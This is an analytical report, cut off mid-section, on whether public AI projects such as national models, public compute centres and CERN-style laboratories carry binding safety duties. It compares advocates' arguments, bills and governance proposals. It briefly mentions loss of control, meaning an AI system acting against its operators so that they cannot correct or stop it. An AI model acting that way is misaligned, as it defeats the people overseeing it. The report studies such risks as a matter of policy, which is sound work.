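# Safety Mandates in Proposals for Public AI: Public Options, Public Compute and National Models

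## What public AI is and what a safety mandate contains

Public AI is artificial intelligence that public bodies fund, provide or govern for general benefit. The term covers finished models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and the data and computing power used to make them. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the leading systems, on machines they own or rent. Governments have started to pay for alternatives. Spain and Switzerland have language models trained on public supercomputers, Japan and Britain have public computing centres for AI work, and the European Union is taking bids for up to seven much larger ones. Some campaigners want a state-run chatbot.

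A government that pays for an AI model, or for the computers used to train or run it, can attach conditions, including ones about safety. For example, it could require tests before release or cut off users who ignore the rules. A safety mandate is a binding duty on a named party to prevent or reduce harm from AI, with someone to check compliance and a consequence for breach. Mentioning safety is much easier than imposing such a duty, and a reader in a hurry can confuse the two.

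Definitions of public AI vary. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for publicly accessible models "funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". These could be offered through a public option (a public service that people may use alongside or instead of private ones), a national agency modelled on a health service, or something like a library that helps people use a range of models. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), which examines nine governments, includes anything a government does to develop AI infrastructure, from chips to applications, but excludes regulation and open-source projects without government backing. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public AI, instead calls for access free or at cost, ultimate control by the public, and funding that keeps the results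 public permanently.

*Policy 101*, by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, has the broadest definition of public AI, which also includes utility-style regulation of private AI companies. Under this definition, a rule for private firms could itself count as public AI, which makes it hard to ask whether public projects carry safety duties. It is clearer to treat regulation as something that may or may not apply to a public project.

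### Where the state comes in

Engineers and policy writers describe AI as a stack, each layer resting on the one below. Public projects join it at four main points.

Computing power, or compute, is the most expensive part of public AI to provide. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together to adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The European Commission puts the cost of each of its planned "gigafactories" at €4–5 billion or more. Data is cheaper to provide. India's national programme, IndiaAI, offers census information and agency reports for training. The next part is the model, which a public institute can train and publish, as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center did with ALIA, a family of models for Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. The last part is a service that people can use, which a published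 model alone doesn't provide. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that a model, unlike ordinary software, needs substantial resources before it is useful, including computing power, further training and oversight.

The layer matters for safety because it determines what a public body can control. A computing centre knows who has applied for time and can withdraw access. Whoever assembles a dataset can leave out dangerous material. A developer can test a model before release but can't recall the weights once strangers have downloaded them. Only the operator of a service can see how people use it and block a request. Vincent and colleagues describe two ways to prevent misuse, monitoring how people use a system and governing how developers create it, and they expect public AI to rely on the second. That suits a public model that anyone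 can run at home, but the operator of a state-run chatbot would waste its main advantage, which is being able to monitor use and block requests.

### Paying, owning, operating, governing

A state can pay for AI without owning any of it, and the EU's AI gigafactories are the clearest case. As Open Future explained in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), EU law allowed public authorities either to contribute to the capital cost or to promise to buy computing time, and the tender took the second route. Private consortia will finance, build and run the centres. The EU will commit at most the equivalent of 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match that. In return, the public side gets a guaranteed share of computing time. No gigafactory exists yet, and the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection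 of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) has a deadline as late as 4 February 2027. India made a similar choice on a smaller scale. Companies kept ownership of the roughly 18,000 chips in its scheme and agreed to rent them out at a discount for an initial three years.

A government can also own part of an AI company without operating its systems. Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in the United States taking stakes in AI companies, as PYMNTS reported in *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026). As a shareholder, the government would have votes and perhaps a board seat, but it would not run the systems. By contrast, the public sector both funds and runs Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), which commercial developers may use alongside researchers.

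Governing means deciding what an AI system is for, who may use it and under what rules. None of the other roles automatically includes it. Cominassi and Bani, in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, warn that a taxpayer-funded model can still be closed to auditors and shaped by whoever built it.

Sitaraman and Parek sort national programmes into four approaches that mix these roles. In outsourced provision, the government obtains resources from private firms. Their American example is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which in May 2025 ran mainly on computing time and model access donated by companies. In networked collaboration, the state funds universities and research institutes, which largely direct themselves. In state-corporate fusion, their description of China and the United Arab Emirates, the state works through investment funds and state-linked companies.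 A public option is publicly funded and run. They argue that outsourcing is quick but leaves a government knowing less about the technology, which could make it harder for that government to judge later whether a supplier met its safety terms. A government that buys computing time also has only the powers its contract gives it, while one that owns and operates the system can give instructions directly.

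### A scale of publicness

Public AI ranges from modest support, such as a grant of computing time, to a model developed by the government. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) cites the French government's donation of supercomputer time to BigScience, a research collaboration that built an openly licensed language model. The writer Ezra Klein has proposed a government-developed "public option" model, which an opponent pictured as "AI.gov" in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026).

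Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, offer a scale for the ground between. They rate a project on three properties: its attributes (can people get at it, inspect it and connect it to other things?), its functions (does it serve public goals?) and control (does the public oversee, fund or produce it?). The result is six levels, each with an example:

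1. Commercial components that anyone can use, such as PyTorch, a programming toolkit that Meta released as open source.
2. Commercial platforms with a public purpose, such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.
3. Public computing centres, such as the EU's AI factories, of which Quartz (2026) counted 19.
4. Public provision of single components, such as Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech.
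5. Complete open systems that depend on commercial computing, such as OLMo, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained on Google's machines.
6. Complete systems on public computing, such as ALIA.

A public supercomputer ranks above Hugging Face on the scale because the public controls it, yet Sieker and colleagues call its public attributes "unclear" unless the funder sets conditions for access. Sitaraman and Parek would exclude several of the examples because no government is in charge of them. Klein's chatbot has no obvious place on the scale, which covers computing power, data and models but not the services built on them. Even the top level is an approximation, since Sieker and colleagues think that few projects, if any, fully meet their definition, partly because one company dominates the supply of chips.

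Safety is not one of the three properties. A project can move from level 3 to level 6 without running any more tests for dangerous capabilities, and a private company at level 1 may run many. Sieker and colleagues address risk separately, in a list of governance principles. One of these, "conditional computing", would tie public investment to rules about how people develop and use the technology. Those rules could include a safety duty, though the condition Sieker and colleagues name is openness.

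### Four things called safety

A promise of "safe AI" can refer to at least four different things.

The most familiar safety problem is harmful output, such as a chatbot that insults its users, gives bad medical advice or produces sexual images of real people. Developers work on this by selecting the training data, training the model further and adding filters around the finished model. Vincent and colleagues mention the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, whose makers removed nudity from its training data.

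A safety mandate can also cover catastrophic risks from misuse or loss of human control. Misuse here means using a model to help make dangerous substances or break into computer systems. Vincent and colleagues list both as risks that grow with a model's abilities. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't correct or stop it. Writers on public AI differ on how much weight to give loss of control. Sieker and colleagues advise governments to treat AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, and a government that follows this advice will probably spend little on preparing for loss of control.

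Facility security guards against intruders, sabotage and the theft of model weights. It protects the machines and whatever is on them, including any dangerous model.

The fourth sense is protection of data and rights, which covers privacy, copyright, freedom of expression and a way to complain. Sieker and colleagues ask public systems to set a high standard for these protections. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends contractual safeguards on data and model weights at public computing centres. The stated worry is supplier lock-in and the extraction of users' data, rather than security.

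Official documents often fail to separate these. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform does list them separately in *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, promising that AI from the centres will follow EU standards on "data protection, safety, security and ethics", but it does not say which harms "safety" covers. The distinction matters because achieving one goal can do nothing for another, or even hurt it. Removing personal details from training data does not stop a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen. Publishing everything about a model helps auditors, but Vincent and colleagues concede that for some models transparency may conflict directly with safety.

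### From an aim to a duty

Four questions separate a mandate from a mention: who is bound, to do what, who checks, and what follows from a breach?

Drafters of principles tend to skip the last two. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, takes up an older criticism that ethical principles can't govern AI by themselves, partly because the field lacks accountability mechanisms. He looks for a remedy in Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The arrangements that lasted tended to include monitoring, and sanctions that rose with the seriousness of the offence. This is evidence by analogy, and the monitors differ. Ostrom's were users of the resource or answered to them, whereas the monitor of a public AI project may be the agency that funded it and would like it to succeed. Graded penalties still carry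 over well, because if the only sanction is to shut a project down, officials will hesitate to use it for anything short of a disaster.

A purpose clause states an aim without telling anyone what to do. An invented example is "The National AI Centre shall promote the safe development of artificial intelligence." It binds the Centre but not the researchers who use its machines. It would be very hard to break, because one lecture a year would arguably count as promotion and "safe" could have any of the four meanings. It also gives nobody the job of checking and sets no consequence if the Centre does badly. An official can still cite the clause to justify a budget for safety research, and a court may consult it when another part of the law is ambiguous.

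Now suppose the drafters write, "Before releasing a model trained at the Centre, a user must test whether it helps people make biological weapons." This specifies who must do what, and when, and which kind of safety is meant. But the user could still run a weak test and ignore the results. So the drafters add that an outside evaluator must review the results and approve the release, and that a user who releases the model without approval must repay the value of the computing time and will lose access to the Centre.

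That is a mandate, but it could still be a poor one. The penalty applies after the weights are public, when no one can take them back. A rich company might choose to breach the clause and repay the money. A model could also pass the test and still leak personal data without breaching the clause, because the duty covers only one kind of harm. The answers to the four questions show whether a duty exists and also determine how much good it does.

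Those answers depend partly on what a project provides and in what legal form, and the main projects differ a good deal in both. The table's entries for NAIRR, Empire AI, Britain, Japan, India and the Emirates are based on Sitaraman and Parek and describe the position in May 2025.

| Country | Project | Layer | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NAIRR pilot | Compute, data, access to models | Federal programme using mainly donated private resources |
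| United States (New York) | Empire AI | Compute | State-funded partnership with universities |
| United States (California) | CalCompute (planned) | Compute | Public cluster that a consortium plans under state law |
| European Union | AI factories | Compute | Supercomputing centres with public and private funding |
| European Union | AI gigafactories (out to tender) | Compute | Consortia or special-purpose companies that sell computing time to public bodies |
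| Spain | ALIA | Models | Project of a public research centre |
| Switzerland | Apertus | Model | Research initiative using the national supercomputing centre |
| United Kingdom | AI Research Resource | Compute | Government-funded supercomputers at universities |
| Japan | ABCI | Compute | Publicly funded and publicly run facility |
| India | IndiaAI | Compute, data, models (planned) | Government programme; private firms own the chips |
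| United Arab Emirates | Falcon | Model | Publicly owned model |

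## Why advocates want public provision and what they say about safety

The case for public AI is mostly about power. Its advocates worry that a few companies will decide how everyone's AI behaves, what it costs and who can use it, and they want governments to build an alternative. Concluding that this alternative would also be safer requires at least one more premise, which only some advocates supply.

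### Public control over design choices

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and his co-author Nathan Sanders have argued for publicly provided AI since 2023, and the Public AI Network credits them with coining the phrase "public AI". They concede that the US government is not a "perfect beacon of transparency" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2023), but they think it riskier to leave AI entirely to companies they regard as demonstrably untrustworthy.

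Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, a short essay from 2024, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI tends to reflect the interests of whoever steers its development.
2. At present, tech billionaires and corporations do the steering.
3. If a transparent and accountable agency trained the models, voters and their representatives could influence the design.
4. A public model would therefore come closer to what the public wants than an unregulated market does.

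The decisions he means include whether to train on copyrighted works, how to share access when demand exceeds computing capacity, and how to license sensitive uses such as policing and medicine. Licensing could prevent some harm, but the rest of the essay is about fairness and access, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in it.

Schneier's argument would be about safety only if he added that the public wants more safety than the companies provide, and that an agency could act on that preference to produce a safer model. He adds neither claim, and neither is obvious. Some members of the public complain that chatbots refuse too many requests. On catastrophic risks, someone has to decide how much a model may tell a stranger about growing a pathogen. Most citizens would probably leave that decision to specialists, in which case the choice of specialists matters more than the public's role.

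Public input doesn't require a public model, either. Brookings' *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, which Sanders and Schneier wrote with Norman Eisen, describes Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, where citizens use chatbots to give their views on AI, in collaboration with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Vincent and colleagues object that most such schemes feed opinions into models that stay under private control. Public AI, they argue, by contrast has enforceable democratic input built in. How enforceable that input is depends on its form, which could range from public hearings to a vote.

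The Public AI Network addresses safety a little more directly. It suggests that accountability could lead builders to leave out harmful features, but says only that public systems "might" include guardrails against tasks with a high risk of use in disinformation campaigns. The Network also wants "binding and meaningful oversight", through either a public regulator or development inside public institutions. Under the second option, the institution that builds the model could end up checking its own work.

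Schneier and Sanders began their 2026 case for public AI with a safety failure. They accused OpenAI of hiding what it knew about the ChatGPT conversations of the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, while it lobbied the Canadian government for business. The Berkman Klein Center's *OpenAI has shown it cannot be trusted. Canada needs nationalized, public AI* (2026) describes their remedy as a model that Canada builds and funds as public infrastructure. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), Schneier and Sanders propose redirecting the country's $2 billion computing strategy towards a "fully open" model.

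Public AI is not a very good remedy for this failure. If people ran a fully open model on their own machines, there would be nobody to notice a dangerous conversation. Officials running a state chatbot could notice one, but only by reading citizens' chats, and someone would still have to decide what they must report and to whom. That reporting rule is the actual safety measure, and Canada could impose it on OpenAI without building its own AI.

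### A standard for companies to match

Schneier's second argument is about competition. A public model would offer a baseline of "price, quality, and ethical development practices", and private companies would have to match or exceed it to keep their customers. He compares it to a public option in health care. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, repeat the argument and point to Switzerland's Apertus as an early example. They admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they put it far ahead on transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules, including those on copyright.

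Competition of this kind improves what customers can see and care about, including price and some kinds of safety. A school choosing a chatbot for children, for example, will probably look at what it says to them. But few customers will choose a chatbot because it refuses to help strangers make weapons, since the benefit goes to other people, and anyone who wants that help will look for a model that gives it. Schneier's argument depends on customers rewarding protection for third parties, and he gives no reason to expect that they will.

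The public model also needs enough users for companies to notice. Vincent and colleagues say public AI will "risk irrelevance" unless it is good or at least competitive, and they call this perhaps its biggest risk. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Apertus isn't competitive yet. A public agency that tried to attract users could face the same pressure as a company to loosen its restrictions.

The Public AI Network makes a version of this argument that relies less on customers. It says that while private firms cut corners, public builders could develop high standards for safe and responsible design, which others could then adopt or governments could mandate. A mandate would be ordinary regulation, but the public model would still help, because a company can't easily tell a regulator that a precaution is impossible when a public laboratory takes it every day. The argument only works if public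 builders do take such precautions. The Network expects them to do so "in response to their public responsibilities", so it is relying on a hope about their motives.

### Learning to regulate by building

*An Alternative to Regulation*, by Vincent and colleagues, also presents public AI as a complement to regulation. They argue mainly that governments need to understand AI to govern it, and that building AI gives officials practical experience they can't get by imposing rules from a distance. They write that there is "no replacement for actually building AI", even for a government that regulates AI companies as heavily as utilities.

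Public AI projects could plausibly improve safety, because someone who has trained models and watched a test give a misleading result will be harder to fool with a company's test report. This argument depends on an unstated assumption that these people, or at least their knowledge, reach the officials who write and enforce the rules. A supercomputing centre and a regulator are usually separate bodies with separate staff. Vincent and colleagues say that capacity builds up "within public bodies" but don't explain how it moves between them. The Public AI Network proposes a "virtuous revolving door", in which people trained on public projects go on to regulators, the civil service and private firms, though most of them could end up at the firms.

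Vincent and colleagues are firmer about misuse of the public model itself. They write that public AI "must have a mechanism" to limit misuse while keeping the model accessible. They present this as an open problem for researchers, along with how a public service could offer a cheaper, lower-quality version of itself that is just as safe. A statute could make addressing either problem a legal duty, but they don't propose one.

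### The national security case

The most explicit safety premises come from Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official. They wrote *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, to refute the idea that the United States must leave its leading AI companies alone to stay ahead of China.

Advocates argue that companies with little competition and no regulation innovate less and abuse their position, and that what is profitable for a company may be bad for the country. A government that depends on one supplier is also exposed to that supplier's politics. Their example is Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite service and withheld it to thwart a Ukrainian attack. They therefore want the government to own and run its own data centres and models alongside private ones, and to regulate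 the private industry like a utility, for instance by keeping chip makers, cloud providers and model developers separate.

All of this concerns independence and market power. Sitaraman and Pascal then add two arguments about safety.

The first argument treats AI safety as a public good. Safety benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so companies spend too little on it. Advocates conclude that the government should be at the cutting edge of safety research. This research requires frontier models, so the government needs facilities where public employees and independent non-profit researchers can build and test them.

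The doubtful step in the advocates' argument is the one from research to building models. Glenn Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, annotated the paper line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI* (October 2024). He calls it "not tractable" for the government to compete with the largest AI companies in order to have models it can inspect, and thinks it should work with them instead. He argues that frontier models will be proprietary, so preventing a disaster will require the industry's cooperation anyway.

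He has a point, since tests on a government model reveal a limited amount about a company's model. But cooperation on a company's terms also has weaknesses. In *Position*, the conference version of their paper on open source, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note that companies may monitor outside evaluators and revoke their access, and that evaluators often can't confirm which version of a model they are testing. A legal power to demand access would solve much of this problem and cost far less than building a frontier model.

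Sitaraman and Pascal's second safety argument is that if an AI system with catastrophic potential appears, it would be better for public employees to encounter it before corporate engineers do. They argue that the government would probably keep it in a closed, classified facility, while companies have an incentive to release products before testing them properly. The government also has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets.

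Lockwood disputes every part of this. He says frontier companies protect their sites at least as well as classified data centres are protected, because they fear the same foreign spies. Nobody he knows in the industry plans to release a superintelligence without adequate testing, he says, and running one would be too expensive for just anyone to get access. He argues that the government has the best record on nuclear weapons because private companies aren't allowed to compete.

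The last reply is fair, though it doesn't show that companies would do as well. The first is unsupported, as is the claim it answers. The reply about testing relies on Lockwood's acquaintances and on cost, but a high running cost limits how many people can use a system without making anyone test it.

Sitaraman and Pascal prefer public employees because they would be accountable to the public through political appointees, Congress and the press, but a classified facility shuts out the press and most of Congress. Sitaraman and Pascal also accept that America must stay at the cutting edge to compete with China. A state laboratory with that mission would be under pressure to work quickly, which could lead it to skip tests even without a profit motive.

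Sitaraman and Pascal's paper asks for strict privacy rules and independent oversight of public AI to protect Americans' rights, because the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk. The paper says a public laboratory would be safer but leaves out the mandate that would help make it so. It doesn't say which test results should halt a project or who could order the halt.

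### Open source that needs public institutions

Tan and colleagues start their argument for public AI with open-source software, which volunteers with ordinary computers can use, change and share. They argue that large AI models cost too much to train and run for this to work, and that the company hosting a model keeps the user feedback that helps improve it. Companies made most of the widely used open models and can stop releasing them. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Llama 4 will be the last in Meta's open family, and say that Alibaba withdrew the free version of its coding tool in April 2026. They conclude that open models need public institutions to pay for them and keep them running.

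Tan and colleagues' evidence includes monthly downloads from Hugging Face. In January 2026, one of Meta's Llama models had about 6 million. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had far fewer, at 900,000, and a recent OLMo model had 170,000. The notable exceptions were models that LAION, another non-profit, built with the help of public supercomputers. CLAP, which links language and audio, had 14 million downloads, and versions of openCLIP, which links language and images, had between 1 and 2 million each. Tan and colleagues take these models as a sign that public backing can help a non-profit match companies. They may be right, but a model that matches text to sounds or pictures does a different job from a general language model, so LAION's success is weaker evidence about what public money would do for general language models.

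These advocates acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because attacking a model to find its faults, aligning it and monitoring it take steady funding that volunteers lack. Their argument for public provision would extend to safety if they added that public money could fill this gap. They make that point only in part, saying that governments "can" concentrate on shared infrastructure and safety instead of competing over user experience.

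Their actual position consists of four principles:

- Public support: public funding and infrastructure should cover data, further training, deployment and everyday running as well as the first round of training.
- Public access: researchers without resources, civic technologists and local communities must be able to build, adapt and use competitive models.
- Public accountability: institutions that answer to the public, such as governments, national laboratories, universities and non-profits, must provide, host and maintain the models.
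- Private commitments: governments or others must encourage or require private actors to make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

Safety appears only in the last of these. Under the principles, public institutions would provide funding, give access and keep the systems running. The money for further training would cover a good deal of alignment work, since developers do much of it at that stage, but the funding wouldn't require any. The accountability principle specifies which institutions should be in charge but not what they must answer for. Elsewhere, Tan and colleagues suggest that funders could require access for auditors as a condition of support. That could become a real duty, but it isn't among the principles.

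Even the private commitment is weak, because "encouraged" is enough to satisfy it. The omission on the public side probably reflects Tan and colleagues' view that the danger comes from companies and that accountable institutions are the remedy. That view is reasonable for monopoly or the sudden withdrawal of a model, but instructions for growing a pathogen are equally dangerous whether they come from a university's server or a company's.

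### Regulation, access and competence

Tan and colleagues argue that regulating AI companies is essential but insufficient, because it can curb harmful behaviour but does little to guarantee access. The Public AI Network argues that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it. It adds that the technology changes too fast for rules to keep up, and that companies may withdraw from a regulated market, as Meta did when it kept one of its models out of the EU.

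These replies are decent on access but concede a lot about safety, because curbing harmful behaviour is most of what a safety advocate wants from the state. Schneier and Sanders seem to agree. They call public AI complementary to direct regulation, and in *How to build AI for democracy* they ask for safety regulations to address the physical effects of AI and robots.

Lockwood asks why, if public AI needs strict privacy rules, only public AI should have them. He would simply regulate data privacy. By the same reasoning, any pre-release tests worth imposing on a public model are also worth imposing on an equally capable private one.

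Another objection is that the market already works, since companies offer capable models cheaply or for free and hosting services run the open ones. Tan and colleagues reply that "access is not governance", because users can't inspect these systems or prevent their withdrawal. Neither argument is about safety. Wider access, whether public or private, also reaches people who would misuse a model, which is why Vincent and colleagues worry about combining openness with limits.

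Critics also question the competence of public bodies, saying that they are slow, can't attract talent and fall under the influence of the interests they deal with. Tan and colleagues call the concern valid but cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes. They add that public money could go to non-profits, and that governments already spend a good deal on buying AI. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid vaccines. If public AI forces the government to hire many more technologists, they see that as a benefit.

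Lockwood thinks such examples are misleading. He argues that the government excelled at things like moon landings because nobody could make money from them, whereas in AI it would be competing with rich companies for the same people. To hire them, it would have to pay some more than the president earns, and they would have to put up with decisions by consensus and colleagues who can't be fired. He doesn't object to public machines, and would build on the current system, in which the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation provide national supercomputers through contractors.

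From what he saw in government supercomputing, Lockwood also thinks its machines are much less reliable than commercial AI clusters. He would love to see a leading government machine train a trillion-parameter model to completion, rather than just for the few steps needed to write a paper. Work also stops when Congress fails to pass a budget. Lockwood's employer, a contractor, kept paying him during one such gap, and he asks what would happen to a data centre full of AI chips in the same situation.

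Lockwood says that he is no expert in AI or policy, and his critique is two years old. Swiss researchers have since trained Apertus on a public supercomputer, although it has far fewer than a trillion parameters. The budget problem does not depend on the state of the technology, and it matters for safety. The Public AI Network warns that companies short of money may cut safety work first, as some did with their ethics teams, but a public service can also run out of money. If the staff who watch for misuse are on unpaid leave, the operator must either take the model offline or run it without monitoring, and a safety mandate would have to specify which.

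Staffing is a less serious problem, because an agency that can't hire enough people to build a frontier model might still hire enough to test one. That favours public testing of private models over the public models that most of these advocates want.

### Public shares in private companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a different route to public control. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take half the stock of every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI receipts and put it in a public fund. It would not create a public model. According to BillTrack50 (2026), he introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 as its only sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day. It will lapse when the current session ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

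The bill contains a safety clause. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. One seat is for an AI safety expert and another is for someone who represents public safety interests.

The commission would also put representatives on company boards. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, quotes the bill as requiring these representatives to advance these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Shareholders could not hold the representatives liable for doing so.

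The bill goes further than a purpose clause because it gives named people votes and board seats to use for public safety and removes a legal reason not to use them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sen. Bernie Sanders promised the power to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". A press release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, quotes him as wanting the public to be able to slow AI down.

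It still falls short of a mandate. The bill's summary doesn't define public safety, and commissioners could trade it off against solvency or jobs. The penalties in the summary are for companies that underpay the tax or fail to file its forms. Under these terms, it would be hard to fault a commissioner who let a company release an untested model.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier oppose the plan, though not outright, because it would give the government a reason to remove regulations and encourage AI even where it's unsuitable. A state that owns half of an industry gains when the industry grows. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that these stakes haven't made the companies greener, and that dependence on them has held back the government's action on climate.

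The bill's design adds to the worry. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could never sell its stock and that Sanders expects citizens to receive payments from company dividends, starting at about $1,000 each a year. Any commissioner who delayed a profitable model on safety grounds would reduce those payments. A government with its own model would have a milder conflict of interest, because it would have a product to defend.

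The American Action Forum objects that federal representatives with identical goals would sit on the boards of competing companies, which could lead to widespread coordination. Some coordination on safety might be welcome, because if every large developer had to run the same test before release, none would fall behind the others by running it. But the bill forbids the commission from using its rights to "coordinate" the companies' competitive conduct, and an agreement among them to delay a release could well fall under that ban.

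Schneier and Nathan Sanders have gone beyond the public option. According to a summary in AInauten's *If the markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US should nationalize them*, they argue that investors have steadily displaced both companies' founding promise to develop AI safely and for humanity's benefit. Removing the investors would remove that pressure, but it would help safety only if the state brought no comparable pressure of its own. Rivalry with China, which features in Sitaraman and Pascal's paper, could be one source of such pressure.

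Draft federal legislation from June 2026 places its checks on private companies. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a draft that would require large frontier developers to hire independent organisations to confirm that they follow their own safety frameworks. FedScoop describes a discussion draft that would write into law the National AI Research Resource, which would provide data, training and other resources for AI development. A programme that lends out computing time is not obviously a frontier developer, so a verification duty on developers might not apply to it.

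## Proposals for public laboratories built around safety or sovereignty

The largest public AI proposals call for a new laboratory that trains frontier models, with several countries sharing the cost. Many are named after CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded by treaty in 1954. The goals are some mixture of safety and sovereignty, which here means not depending on American or Chinese companies for an important technology. These goals can conflict because a laboratory has to produce good models soon to provide sovereignty, but may have to work slowly to be safe.

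Europe had several rival plans by mid-2024. *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) listed, among others, a "CERN for AI in Science" from the European Commission's scientific advisers and a long-standing "moonshot" from a confederation of European AI laboratories. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, then produced the most detailed version. Its *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki et al., September 2024) argued for the institution, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) set out how it would run.

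The confederation, now called CAIRNE, wants a closer copy of the physics laboratory. Its chair and deputy chair, Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, argue for a research centre with its own treaty. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, prefer the example of the European aircraft maker. They want countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain to combine their separate efforts in a "Public AI Company" that sells access to frontier models. (Joshua Tan also led the paper on open source discussed earlier.)

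| | Centre for Future Generations | CAIRNE | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A board of politicians from the member countries | A treaty organisation; each country sends one scientist and one politician | A company that joins national laboratories and firms, in a form still to be agreed |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years, from the EU, member countries and companies | Public money only, guaranteed by treaty | About $150,000 of computing time for a three-month start, then public and private investment |
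| What it would build | General-purpose models, applications and hardware | A single large research centre for AI | Frontier models and one shared service for using them |
| What it would share | Open models at first, with tighter limits as risks grow | Knowledge that visiting researchers take home | Existing open models at first |

Juijn and colleagues estimate that their proposed laboratory would cost €31.5 billion. This includes €13 billion for chips, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €5 billion for the links between chips and €4.5 billion for staff, with the rest going to energy and other running costs. The money would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's best chips of the time, enough to match the leading companies by 2026. Matching them would probably cost more now.

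### Who could stop a training run or a release

Petropoulos and colleagues give the fullest answer, proposing a board of politicians that would have to approve any major decision to scale up or release a model. Countries that paid more could have more votes, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The supermajority rule encourages caution if the laboratory needs the votes to start a training run, but discourages it if the board needs them to stop one.

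A separate board of independent experts would advise the politicians on these decisions. It would also help the laboratory's managers write a safety framework, with stricter rules for models that pass set levels of ability. A model that became good enough at synthetic biology, for example, might need extra monitoring and better protection against theft. The experts would then audit whether the laboratory followed the framework.

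This comes close to a safety mandate. The laboratory would have duties, someone would check that it met them, and the politicians could replace the executive director. But the experts could only make recommendations, and they would audit rules they had helped to write. The director of security, who would share responsibility for enforcing the framework, would owe the job to the executive director. The politicians would have no formal external oversight, so safety would ultimately depend on the governments that had paid for a competitive laboratory.

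Petropoulos and colleagues would also reserve at least a quarter of computing power and staff spending for foundational research. On the 2024 figures, that is 50,000 chips and about €1.1 billion in staff costs over three years. The research would include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour. This quota is a much firmer commitment than a purpose clause. However, it also covers work on more reliable reasoning, which any company would fund because it makes a model more useful, and a director under pressure could use much of the quota for that work.

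The laboratory's models would pass through up to three kinds of release as they became more capable:

1. The laboratory would publish the weights, so that small firms could build on them.
2. Once open release became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified firms in exchange for funding.
3. For models with extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model only through its own service.

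The order is sensible, but the laboratory has to recognise a dangerous model before publishing it. Juijn and colleagues propose a unit to help with this, which would assess models from inside and outside the laboratory. It would report dangerous abilities to governments, but others would have to act on its reports. It would be independent of regulators, so that companies would have less reason to hide incidents from it.

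CAIRNE's leaders say much less about safety. Hoos and Irgens list six features that made CERN successful, including its treaty, its stable funding and its concentration of people in one place. None concerns safety, which is unsurprising in a list drawn from a physics laboratory. One would still help with safety, because each country would send a scientist as well as a politician to the governing body. People who understood a technical risk would then have a formal place in the decision, whereas Petropoulos and colleagues give them only an advisory role. The confederation's earlier plan, CLAIRE and euRobotics' *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has "safe" in its title, but the word refers to physical interaction with the real world, as with robots.

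### Safety as an optional extra in Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues compare five ways for a country to get frontier AI. It can import private models, import open ones, back local companies, fund a national laboratory or join a research consortium. They judge each option by whether it competes with the leading laboratories, generates public value and protects national sovereignty.

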